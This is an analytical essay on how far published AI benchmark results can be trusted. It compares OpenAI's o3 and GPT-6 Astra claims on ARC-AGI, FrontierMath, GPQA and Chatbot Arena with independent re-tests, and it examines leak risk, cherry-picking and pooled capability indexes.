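In June 2025, ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* still called the o3-preview result a breakthrough. The April figures fit that description, since a model without direct ARC training had done much better than o1. They give less support to Chollet's statement that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, because it solved many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but almost none in ARC-AGI-2.

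### The sceptics' reading

Gary Marcus, in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, accepted that the test had followed ARC's rules but criticized the impression OpenAI had given. Viewers of the livestream could easily have thought that the model took the test with no preparation, as a person would, when it had trained on hundreds of examples. He also objected that the charts left out strong results by other groups, including one from MIT about halfway between o1 and o3-preview. He wrote that the most useful experiment would have been to test the model without the ARC training, and Chollet publicly agreed.

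A forum post, *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated :(*, made the point more strongly, arguing that ARC tests general intelligence only if the model has not trained on it. The post acknowledged that the rules allow developers to use the public training set.

The April results count against part of this criticism. If ARC training had fully explained o3-preview's lead over o1, the released model should have scored about the same as o1, but it scored 18 points higher. Marcus's complaint about the presentation still holds, as does his point that o3-preview's score can't be compared directly with the scores of people who had never practised.

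anokas, in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, offers a different reason for doubt. A model that loses track of a large grid of digits will fail a puzzle however well it reasons. If o3-preview was the first model that could handle grids of the size ARC uses, many puzzles would have come within its reach at once, and the jump would overstate how much its reasoning had improved. The April scores can't settle this, because ARC Prize did not report them by grid size.

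### Whether o3 found the intended rules

A model can also produce the right grid for the wrong reason. To find out how often this happens, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested the released o3 and two other models on ConceptARC. ConceptARC has 480 test grids in the style of ARC but simpler, built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". The models had to state the rule in words as well as produce the grid. The researchers then judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that fit the examples, or wrong.

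One task is to remove the top and bottom objects from a grid. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the number that stands for each colour, and removed the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. The colour numbers are arbitrary, so no rule should depend on them.

The table covers text versions of the puzzles, attempted at medium effort with access to Python. The last three columns divide up only the correct grids.

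| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| People | 73% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

o3 produced slightly more correct grids than people did, but 27% of them came with an unintended or wrong rule. The figure for people is 9%, leaving out the fifth or so of their rules that were too unclear to classify. (Beger and colleagues give 7%, which counts the unclear rules in the total.)

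Multiplying the columns gives a stricter score, the share of test grids with both the right answer and the intended rule. o3 scores 55%, and people score between 54% and 68%, depending on how many of the unclear rules were the intended ones. On this score o3 loses its lead over people and may fall behind them, though most of its correct answers did rest on the intended rule.

A stated rule may not be how the model solved the puzzle, although the rule and the grid matched in over 90% of the cases checked. The models were also inconsistent. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the test grids three times, o3's rule fell into the same category every time in only 54% of cases. People saw coloured pictures while the models saw digits. Given digits, people might have used some of the same shortcuts, but nobody has tested this.

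When o3 got the puzzles as images, its score instead understated how often it found the intended rule. It produced the right grid only 29.2% of the time but stated the intended rule 40.0% of the time. In text, too, its weakest group was "clean up" puzzles, where the solver has to reproduce a large grid with small corrections. o3 scored 46.7% on these and people scored 89%. This lends some support to anokas's view that handling grids is part of the difficulty.

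In a preliminary experiment with a later model, GPT-5.2, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits in the public ARC puzzles with symbols such as "?" and "&". The rules stayed the same, but the average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers conclude that the model had overfitted to the digits. Part of the drop may instead have occurred because symbols are harder for a language model to process, and the model kept most of its ARC-AGI-1 score.

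ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so models may have trained on it. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) used a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles of this kind, each with ten test grids instead of the usual three. The best open model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. A model that had found the intended rule should rarely solve only some of a puzzle's grids, unless it makes mistakes in applying the rule.

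Yet the models were not just guessing. Qwen solved all ten grids on more than the roughly 1% of puzzles expected if it had an independent 63% chance on each grid. Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models' internal activity grouped puzzles by the operation they require, such as recolouring or moving objects, even when the rules were quite different. They did not test o3, but their results suggest that reasoning models can learn general operations and still apply them unreliably.

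## Re-tests of o3 on FrontierMath and other examinations

o3's score on FrontierMath fell even more steeply than its ARC score when an outsider tested the released model. OpenAI had announced a score of over 25% the previous December. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that on 18 April 2025, two days after the model came out, Epoch AI published a score of about 10%. Epoch ranked o3 third, behind o4-mini, which scored between 15% and 19%, and the older o3-mini.

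Chance is very unlikely to explain the 15-point gap between the two scores. Epoch used 290 problems, so its score of 10% has a standard error of 1.8 points. OpenAI may have used an earlier version of the benchmark with 180 problems, which would give its score of 25% a standard error of 3.2 points. The gap would then be about four times its standard error of 3.7 points, and chance alone would produce one that large about once in 20,000 tries.

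Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's tests. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, more computation or a different set of problems. The model had also changed.

### Different problems and a different model

The change of problems could explain part of the drop but not all of it. A quarter of 180 problems is 45. If Epoch kept all 180 in the larger set of 290, those 45 correct answers would give o3-preview a score of 15.5% even if it had failed all 110 newer problems.

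Both scores also come from a problem set with many errors. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of the problems had errors, but in June 2026 it corrected 123 of the 300 problems in the first three tiers and removed another five. All models then scored higher, though their ranking stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Both o3 scores are therefore probably too low, but the errors don't explain why one was more than twice the other.

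The change of model at first seems a better explanation. The released o3 was smaller than o3-preview, and OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the company had made it more cost-efficient and more useful in general, as Candid.Technology reported. On ARC-AGI-1, the released model scored 23 points lower than the cheaper o3-preview run.

However, o3-preview also had a low FrontierMath score, as Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, pointed out in a comment on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay by a European AI Office employee writing in a personal capacity. OpenAI had announced two scores each for o3 and o3-mini, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, also notes that OpenAI's lower December score for o3 matched Epoch's result.

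So o3-preview in a modest setting did about as well as the released o3 did in Epoch's test. The change of model may have lowered the score by a few points, but most of the gap already existed in December between two ways of running o3-preview.

### The o3-mini discrepancy

The results for o3-mini support the same conclusion. OpenAI and Epoch tested a model of that name within weeks of each other. When OpenAI released it on 31 January 2025, the company reported provisionally that it solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt, at high reasoning effort and with a Python tool (OpenAI, 2025). Epoch tested the public version at high effort and got 11%. If OpenAI used the 180 older problems, the gap is more than five standard errors.

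Access to Python can't be the whole explanation, because Epoch's harness lets models run Python too. But each program can run for at most 30 seconds, and nothing carries over from one program to the next. OpenAI didn't describe its own tool.

A harder mix of problems is also unlikely to be the main reason. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 28% of the problems in what was then the hardest tier, so in OpenAI's set-up, even a test made up entirely of those problems would have lowered the score by only about four points. But in Epoch's tests, o3-mini at medium effort did much better on the easiest tier than on the other two, so the set-up seems to have mattered most on hard problems.

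Repeated attempts don't explain it either, because the 32% came from first attempts. Without tools, o3-mini solved only 20% of the problems even with eight tries at each.

The remaining explanation is longer reasoning and a harness that makes good use of it. Glazer had the model's reasoning from the high-scoring o3-mini run and called it "extremely long". The model questioned its own steps, caught many of its mistakes and backtracked until it found a solution it was confident in. He was fairly sure that nobody could get that performance from the public version.

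Epoch's harness allowed much less of this. Until November 2025, Epoch stopped each model at 100,000 tokens per problem, less than twice what o3-preview used for a single sample of an ARC puzzle. In its most expensive ARC run, o3-preview used about 57 million tokens per puzzle. OpenAI hasn't published the figure for FrontierMath, but if it was similar, it was hundreds of times Epoch's limit.

Raising the token limit would not have been enough by itself. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), GPT-5 scored 25% with the usual limit and 29% with ten times as many tokens. It had exceeded the usual limit on only 3% of the problems, so part of the rise was probably luck. A model must also be able to use the extra tokens, or have a harness that makes it keep going.

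Other results also suggest that a harness can make a difference of this size. On SWE-bench Verified, o3-mini solved 39% of the tasks with a public harness called Agentless and 61% with OpenAI's internal tools. On FrontierMath, a later OpenAI system called ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other model had solved in any of Epoch's recorded runs, probably because it could search the web.

The most likely explanation for both FrontierMath gaps is therefore that OpenAI used far more computation per problem, in a harness built to use it. The published results don't show how much the computation and the harness each contributed. A customer in April 2025 could realistically expect o3 to score 10%, though the 25% may still have accurately described what OpenAI could do in-house.

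### What a 25% score was worth

Even people close to the benchmark found the score hard to interpret. The essay's author asked Glazer about the result the day after the announcement. Glazer was shocked by it and expected o3 to win an easy gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A few weeks later, o3-mini had a similar FrontierMath score but, as far as the author knew, could not solve any recent olympiad problem. It also did worse on Hungarian school competitions than the author did in ninth grade.

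One problem o3-mini failed concerns a grasshopper that jumps between positive whole numbers and visits each exactly once. The question is whether the lengths of its jumps can include every positive whole number exactly once. Five Hungarian pupils in the eighth and ninth grades had solved the problem in December, but o3-mini got even the yes-or-no answer wrong every time.

The author used the ordinary chat version, so OpenAI's more expensive set-up might have done better. Still, the released o3 scored only 7 of 42 points on the 2025 olympiad, even with many attempts at each problem.

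The format of FrontierMath probably explains much of this, because a model can sometimes reach the final answer without the reasoning the problem's author had in mind. A mathematician who wrote problems for the benchmark commented under the essay that they vary greatly in how easy they are to guess. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that in a later test, GPT-5.2 Pro solved two problems by Jay Pantone correctly but used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. A high score is good evidence that a model can find answers of this kind, but weaker evidence that it can do research mathematics.

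### OpenAI's access to the problems

FrontierMath had seemed safe from leaks because its problems were unpublished. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) described "a bit of a benchmarking scandal" when people learned how closely OpenAI was involved.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and had access to both the questions and the solutions. Epoch may test any company's model on them but needs OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else. OpenAI was to get the questions but not the solutions for a holdout set of 50 problems. Epoch was still finishing that set in January, a month after OpenAI announced o3's score.

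Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. On 20 December, the day of the livestream, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. Many of the more than 60 mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known that OpenAI was paying. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu admitted that Epoch should have pushed harder for permission to tell them.

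With this access, OpenAI could have trained a model on the solutions, which the verbal agreement forbade. It could have tested several versions of the model on the problems and kept the best one. It could also have adjusted the harness until the score looked good, without training on anything.

A forum post by bruce quotes an OpenAI employee named Nat, who said the company had not trained on FrontierMath or anything derived from it. He also said that it downloaded the problems long after finalizing the training data, and looked at o3's results only after choosing the version to announce. Outsiders can't check this. Even if it is true, OpenAI could still have tried several harnesses or compute settings and announced the best result.

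Glazer believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the holdout set. No one could fairly claim to know more in January 2025. OpenAI's access to the problems is a reason to start with a higher estimate of the chance of a leak than for a test no developer has seen. It isn't evidence that a leak occurred, because OpenAI would have had the same access whether or not there was one.

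The later drop to 10% isn't evidence of a leak either. Epoch calls its 290 problems private because the public can't see them, but OpenAI has all the questions and 237 of the solutions. If OpenAI's models had memorised those solutions, the released o3 should have done well in Epoch's test too, unless the company had removed the problems from its training data in the meantime. The long working in the high-scoring o3-mini run also counts somewhat against a leak, since a model that has memorised an answer needs less working to produce it.

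### Scores on the held-out problems

A holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen would have been a good test of o3-preview's 25% score on FrontierMath. If the score was genuine, the model should have solved 12 or 13 of them. If leaked solutions had raised the score from 10%, it should have solved about five.

Epoch has since made this comparison for later OpenAI models. Tier 4 is the set of 48 very hard problems that Epoch added in 2025, and OpenAI has the solutions to 28 of them. The GPT-5 Pro figures are from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and count problems the model solved in at least one of two runs. The GPT-5.4 Pro figures are from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

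| Model | Problems | Solved, where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, where it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI lacks, the opposite of what a leak would produce. Epoch saw no evidence of overfitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's result. But the three results are not independent, because the models faced the same 48 problems. The problems with held-out solutions may also be easier, in which case a leak could have raised the scores on the other 28 without closing the gap.

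In the last row, by contrast, GPT-5.4 Pro did 10 points better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has, but the standard error of that gap is about 7.5 points, so it isn't significant. The 95% interval runs from about 5 points better on the held-out problems to about 25 points better on the others. The comparison therefore rules out a very large leak but not a moderate one.

A tester could get a better answer by running other companies' models on the same two groups of problems. Those companies can't see either group, so their models' scores would show whether one group is easier. If OpenAI's models gained more than the others on the 237 problems, a leak would be a likely reason.

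None of this tests o3-preview directly, since OpenAI trained these models later and could have handled the problems differently. But it does make it less likely that OpenAI routinely trains on FrontierMath solutions, because doing so should give its models a clear advantage on the problems it owns, and the Tier 4 results show no sign of one.

### Eight developers' scores on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI checked whether developers' scores are generally unreliable, as the FrontierMath gaps could suggest. It took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the published score on GPQA Diamond, a science test, with its own.

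The developers' scores ranged from 2.7 points below Epoch's, for Mistral Large, to 2.8 points above, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch measured 84.5%. None of the eight differences was statistically significant. Six of the developers' scores were higher than Epoch's, but that wouldn't be unusual by chance, and the average difference was only 0.7 points.

Epoch's standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points, so the comparison could only have revealed a developer's inflated score if the inflation was at least about 4 to 6 points. An exaggeration of 15 points, the size of the o3 gap on FrontierMath, would have been obvious, but one of 2 points would have been missed. The threshold is probably higher than it needs to be, because it doesn't account for both scores coming from the same questions.

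The comparison covers a single test and one model per developer, and it doesn't include o3. The figure for Mistral Large came from another tester, whose result Mistral had endorsed. GPQA scores are also less affected by the differences in test setup that mattered on FrontierMath, since a model can answer the questions without tools and usually without an enormous compute budget.

The agreement between the two scores shows that, on a standard test with standard settings, these developers reported scores that other people can reproduce. This makes it more likely that the o3 and o3-mini gaps came from unusual settings than from false reporting. It doesn't rule out leaked questions, because Epoch used the same questions in its re-test.

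### o3's other December scores

OpenAI's later figures for the released o3 are close to the December ones on GPQA and AIME. On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI reported 87.7% for o3-preview on the December livestream, as Willison recorded, and later 83.3% for the released o3 without tools. With 198 questions, the 4.4-point gap is about 1.2 standard errors if one ignores that both models answered the same questions, so it may be due to chance or a slightly weaker model.

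On AIME 2024, o3 scored 96.7% in December, and OpenAI later reported 95.2% for the released model. The scores are not quite comparable because the later test allowed tools. On AIME 2025, OpenAI reported 98.4% with a Python tool, while Balunovic and colleagues measured 89.2% in an independent test without voting, a difference of less than three problems out of 30. Both AIME 2025 results are open to the objection that o3 came out after the exam.

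OpenAI itself ran the software tests whose results it published with the April release, so they are not re-tests. It claimed new records on SWE-bench Verified and on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. Its SWE-bench scores cover only 477 of the 500 tasks, because the other 23 don't run on its systems. This matters little, since a model that solved 70% of the 477 would score between 66.8% and 71.4% on the full set, depending on how it did on the missing tasks. The choice of harness, which moved o3-mini's score by 22 points, matters far more to anyone trying to reproduce such a result.

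The table lists the main claims next to the closest later measurements. Only the o3-mini row compares models that had the same name and were available at the same time.

| OpenAI's claim | Later measurement | Likeliest reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, ARC-AGI-1: 75.7% with six samples | Released o3: 53% (independent) | Smaller model and less computation, perhaps also no direct ARC training |
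| o3-preview, FrontierMath: over 25% | Released o3: about 10% (independent) | Much more computation in OpenAI's own harness |
| o3-mini, FrontierMath: over 32% with Python | 11%, also with Python (independent) | Much longer reasoning in OpenAI's own harness |
| o3-preview, AIME 2024: 96.7% | Released o3, AIME 2025: 89.2% (independent) | Different problems and possibly voting, but small enough to be chance |
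| o3-preview, GPQA Diamond: 87.7% | Released o3: 83.3% (OpenAI) | Different model, but small enough to be chance |

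## Which tasks and results get reported

The re-tests suggest that OpenAI's choice of settings accounts for much of the gap on FrontierMath. Similar choices affect nearly every published result. Developers choose which benchmarks, settings and model versions to report, test-makers often keep only the tasks that current models fail, and journalists tend to repeat the largest gain. Even when the reported number is accurate, these choices may make the improvement look larger or more general than it is.

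### One jump out of ten

In the earlier invented example, a benchmark jump had a probability of 0.6 if a model had made a large general gain and 0.02 if it hadn't. Suppose the developer runs ten such benchmarks and announces only the best result. If the ten are independent, a model with no large gain has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%, chance of at least one jump. A model with a large gain is almost certain to show at least one. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 5.5 instead of 30, and the reader's belief in a large gain rises from 20% to 58% instead of 88%.

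Suppose the developer publishes all ten results and only one is a jump. The ratio is 30 × (0.4/0.98)⁹, or about 0.01, and belief in a general gain falls below 1%. Real benchmarks overlap, so the true effect would be weaker. Still, whether the same jump counts for or against a general gain depends on the other nine results.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Developers can also choose which version of a model to report. On the website Chatbot Arena, users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site's operator, LMArena, uses the votes to score each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many private variants there and could publish only the best one. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted ten variants from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Including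 the Arena's separate leaderboard for images, Meta had 43. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

If all 27 variants were equally good, their scores would differ only by chance. On a bell curve, each variant has a 97.4% probability of scoring less than 1.95 standard deviations above the average. The probability that all 27 do so is 0.974²⁷, or about one half, so the best of them would typically score about two standard deviations above the average.

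Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice, without telling LMArena, and it scored 1052 and 1069. Four other models ranked between the two copies. The margins of error were about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical models would gain a little over 20 points by chance.

The paper's simulations give larger but inconsistent gains, about 50 points from 20 variants in one passage and about 100 points from 10 in another. These can't both be right for the same simulation, because adding variants can only raise the expected best score. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's operators objected that the result depended on a spread the researchers had picked arbitrarily. They put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new users vote. They added that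 the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error.

LMArena is right that fresh votes will remove the effect of luck, but variants can also differ in quality. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so part of it is probably real. Choosing the better version then gives a lasting advantage. LMArena considers this a good thing because it helps developers find their best models.

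Choosing the version that Arena voters prefer is good if the aim is to please them, but that version may be no better at anything else. Fresh votes also can't help if the company releases a different version from the one it tested. Forlini (2026) recalls in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that Meta denied having published Llama 4 results from an internal version, and that its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted the company had "fudged" the results.

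The two sides also disagreed about access. Singh and colleagues called private testing an unstated policy for favoured companies and found no academic lab using it. LMArena replied that it had published the policy in March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release.

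### What OpenAI published about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's launch post of 3 September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 31 ability tests, not counting safety tests and combined indexes. Astra scored higher on all 31. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its own set of tests, Astra did worse than Sol on several, including banking support, scientific programming and long-context reasoning. A complete set of results would therefore have been less flattering to Astra.

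The newsletter Tech Trenches pointed out that OpenAI had left out GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. A missing result is weak evidence of a bad one, since a company may drop a test for other reasons. The omission counts for a little more here because Astra also did worse than Sol on an economically weighted test that Artificial Analysis ran. But OpenAI did publish results that favoured a rival, such as those for Humanity's Last Exam, on which Astra scored 57.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

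Each score in the post is the highest the model reached at any reasoning effort. Forlini reports that a draft for journalists listed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, whereas the final post listed 99.9%. ARC Prize had measured 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI had probably just switched to the better setting. Taking the best of several settings, like taking the best of several runs, raises every score slightly through luck.

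### Five revised results

OpenAI published the post shortly after 2 p.m., withdrew it and put it back later that afternoon. OpenAI would not explain why, but said the reason had nothing to do with the scores. Forlini compared archived copies and found that the results on five benchmarks had changed. The last column shows the results on OpenAI's page a week later.

| Benchmark | Model | First version | After republication | 10 September |
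|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| ExploitBench, recent vulnerabilities | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | GPT-6 Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
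| HealthBench Professional | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

The changes to the first two benchmarks and to Terminal-Bench made Astra look better against its rivals or its predecessor, while the changes to ExploitBench and HealthBench made it look worse. The Next Web wrote that the changes mostly favored Astra, which was fair for the large ones on launch day. OpenAI later reversed those, and the changes that lasted raised Astra's score by 0.2 points, Claude Fable 5.1's by 1.5 and Claude Opus 5's by 1.9. But the figures more flattering to Astra were online when most people first saw the post.

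Some of the changes are smaller than they look. The FrontierMath percentages are consistent with a set of 41 problems, so Fable's drop from 87.8% to 78% would mean four fewer correct answers. OpenAI told Forlini that most scores vary by a few points depending on the exact model version, the software and the run. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel AI also thought late changes were normal but wanted companies to say what they had changed.

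Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford said that companies can quickly re-run tests under different conditions to get a better score, and criticised how little OpenAI had disclosed about its hallucination test. OpenAI's technical report on Astra doesn't give the number of test items, so outsiders can't calculate whether a change from 4.2% to 2% is within the noise.

The ExploitBench change shows how much a comparison between models can depend on the choice between two defensible settings. In a footnote, OpenAI attributes Sol's 5.5% to a 300-turn limit that customers would not face, and gives 11.5% for a run that hit fewer limits. But OpenAI told Forlini that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level it doesn't sell for Sol. Astra scored 39%, seven times the lower figure and 3.4 times the higher one.

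### Tests made from questions that models failed

Test-makers want a benchmark to leave room for improvement, so they often try candidate questions on existing models and discard those the models can answer. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam did this with leading models of 2024, including GPT-4o. BIG-Bench Hard consists of 23 tasks on which earlier language models had not beaten the average human rater. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize excluded puzzles that competition programs had solved in 2020.

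Filtering out the questions a model answered correctly can make its score rise later even if the model hasn't improved. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 200 questions on a 1,000-question test and never solves the other 800. In one run it gets about 100 right. The test-maker discards those and keeps the other 900, so the model's recorded score on the new test is 0%. But about 100 of the remaining questions are ones it solves half the time, so in a second run it will get about 50 right and score about 5.6%.

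The rebound comes entirely from sampling noise and can't exceed the model's average score on the original questions, which was 10% here. The test-maker can shrink it by running the model several times before filtering. If the model gets four tries at each question, only about 12 of the 200 questions it can solve remain after filtering, and its next score is about 0.8%.

Repeated runs don't make the comparison with other models fair, though. An equally good rival might solve a different 200 questions half the time. The original filter would remove none of those questions, so the rival would score 100 out of 900, or 11%, against a recorded 0% for the first model. The rival would look like a large advance even though it was no better. A fairer baseline is an older model that wasn't used to choose the questions.

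A rebound of a few points is far too small to explain o3-preview's lead on ARC-AGI-1 or FrontierMath. It matters more when a model scores only a few points on a new and very hard test, a result that developers sometimes present as the first sign of a new ability.

### The rise that makes the headline

Journalists then choose from what the developers have published. The comparison that spread after Astra's launch was its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 against Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. That 92-point rise is the largest among the 31 tests in OpenAI's table, where the median rise is 8.5 points. With the same harness for both models, the rise on ARC-AGI-3 would be 55 points, less than the 65 points Astra gained on a test of reading sheet music.

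A reader who hears only about the largest rise will greatly overestimate the typical one. The median is also an imperfect measure, because OpenAI chose the tests and Sol had already scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which left Astra little room to improve there.

### One scale for many tests

A better remedy is to pool many benchmarks into a single scale, so that no one test determines the result. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that each model has one level of capability, *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. The predicted score is:

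score = 1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Much weaker models all score near 0% and much stronger ones near 100%. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the scores at once. The models don't all need to have taken the same tests, as long as the tests they took overlap enough.

The curve also explains why the choice of benchmark matters so much. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 4 and a model improves by 0.5 units. If the model starts 0.5 units below the benchmark's difficulty, its score rises from 12% to 50%. If it starts 1.5 units below, the same improvement raises its score from 0.2% to only 1.8%. Anyone who picks the test with the largest rise is therefore partly picking the test whose difficulty is close to the model's ability.

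Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick the scores they report, so it adds its own tests and independent leaderboards, whose results appear whether they are good or bad.

Pooling doesn't remove the other causes of inflated scores. If a developer trains on many popular benchmarks, its model's pooled score will rise too. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open models do this more aggressively. Ho and colleagues warn that harnesses and inference compute also affect the underlying scores. They think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

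### Whether o3 and Astra stand out

On both scales, the released o3 is an ordinary step forward. The index figures are from Epoch AI's list of models by release date.

| Model | Released | Ho and colleagues' scale | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.77 | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 | 142.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.51 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 | 150.0 |

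Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improve by 0.55 units a year. At that rate, the expected gain in the four months between o1 and o3 was 0.18, and the actual gain was 0.23. On Epoch's index, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared. At that rate, the expected gain from o1 to o3 was 4.6 points, and the actual gain was 4.4.

The first reasoning models raised the best score on Epoch's index by much more than o3 did. In September 2024, o1-mini beat the previous best by 6.6 points, and o1 added another 6.0 three months later. o3 beat the best earlier model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, by only 2.4. Single tests had given a different impression, because o1's 35% on ARC-AGI-1 had attracted far less attention than o3-preview's 87.5%.

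Neither scale includes o3-preview. If it was as generally capable as the released o3, OpenAI had a model in December 2024 that was about four months ahead of the best released one. That would be a real lead, though companies often have better models than the ones they sell.

Ho and colleagues also looked for a change in the rate of progress and found that it nearly doubled in about April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because their method also found an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none.

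Astra's rank depends on the index. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 61 on the firm's Intelligence Index, the same as Sol and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. It gained two points on the firm's separate coding index. But MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* reports a record score for Astra on Epoch's index. A pooled score depends on which tests it includes and how much each one counts. The day after Astra's launch, according to The Next Web, Artificial Analysis replaced its index with a version that had harder tasks and more private questions.

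### What a pooled score can hide

A model can improve greatly in one ability while its pooled score stays nearly flat. In a simple average of 20 tests, a 55-point gain on one test and no change on the others raises the average by less than three points. Astra's 55-point gain on ARC-AGI-3 and its flat score on the Intelligence Index can therefore both be right. Astra may have become far better at learning unfamiliar games without becoming much better at most other things.

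Ho and colleagues found differences of this kind between companies. On SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark, Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. The researchers cite an analysis by Greg Burnham in which two numbers per model explained most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first was roughly general capability, and Burnham called the second "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

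Epoch acknowledges that a highly specialised model may score low on Epoch's index despite being very capable in its field, and publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. For a claim about mathematics, the mathematics index is the better evidence, because it pools several tests without diluting a mathematical advance with results on unrelated tasks. An index can't help when only one benchmark measures an ability. The best check then is a second test of the same ability, written by someone else.

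## What later models scored, and at what price

OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so nobody outside the company could try it on other tasks. Within a year, however, customers could use later models that matched its scores on ARC-AGI-1. The price of those scores has since fallen from thousands of dollars per puzzle to two cents.

### Two years of ARC scores

The table gives scores on ARC Prize's semi-private sets. Known or estimated costs per puzzle are in brackets.

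| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% ($26) | about 4% (estimate) |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% ($4,560) | up to 15–20% (estimate) |
| April 2025 | o3, medium effort | 53% | 2.9% |
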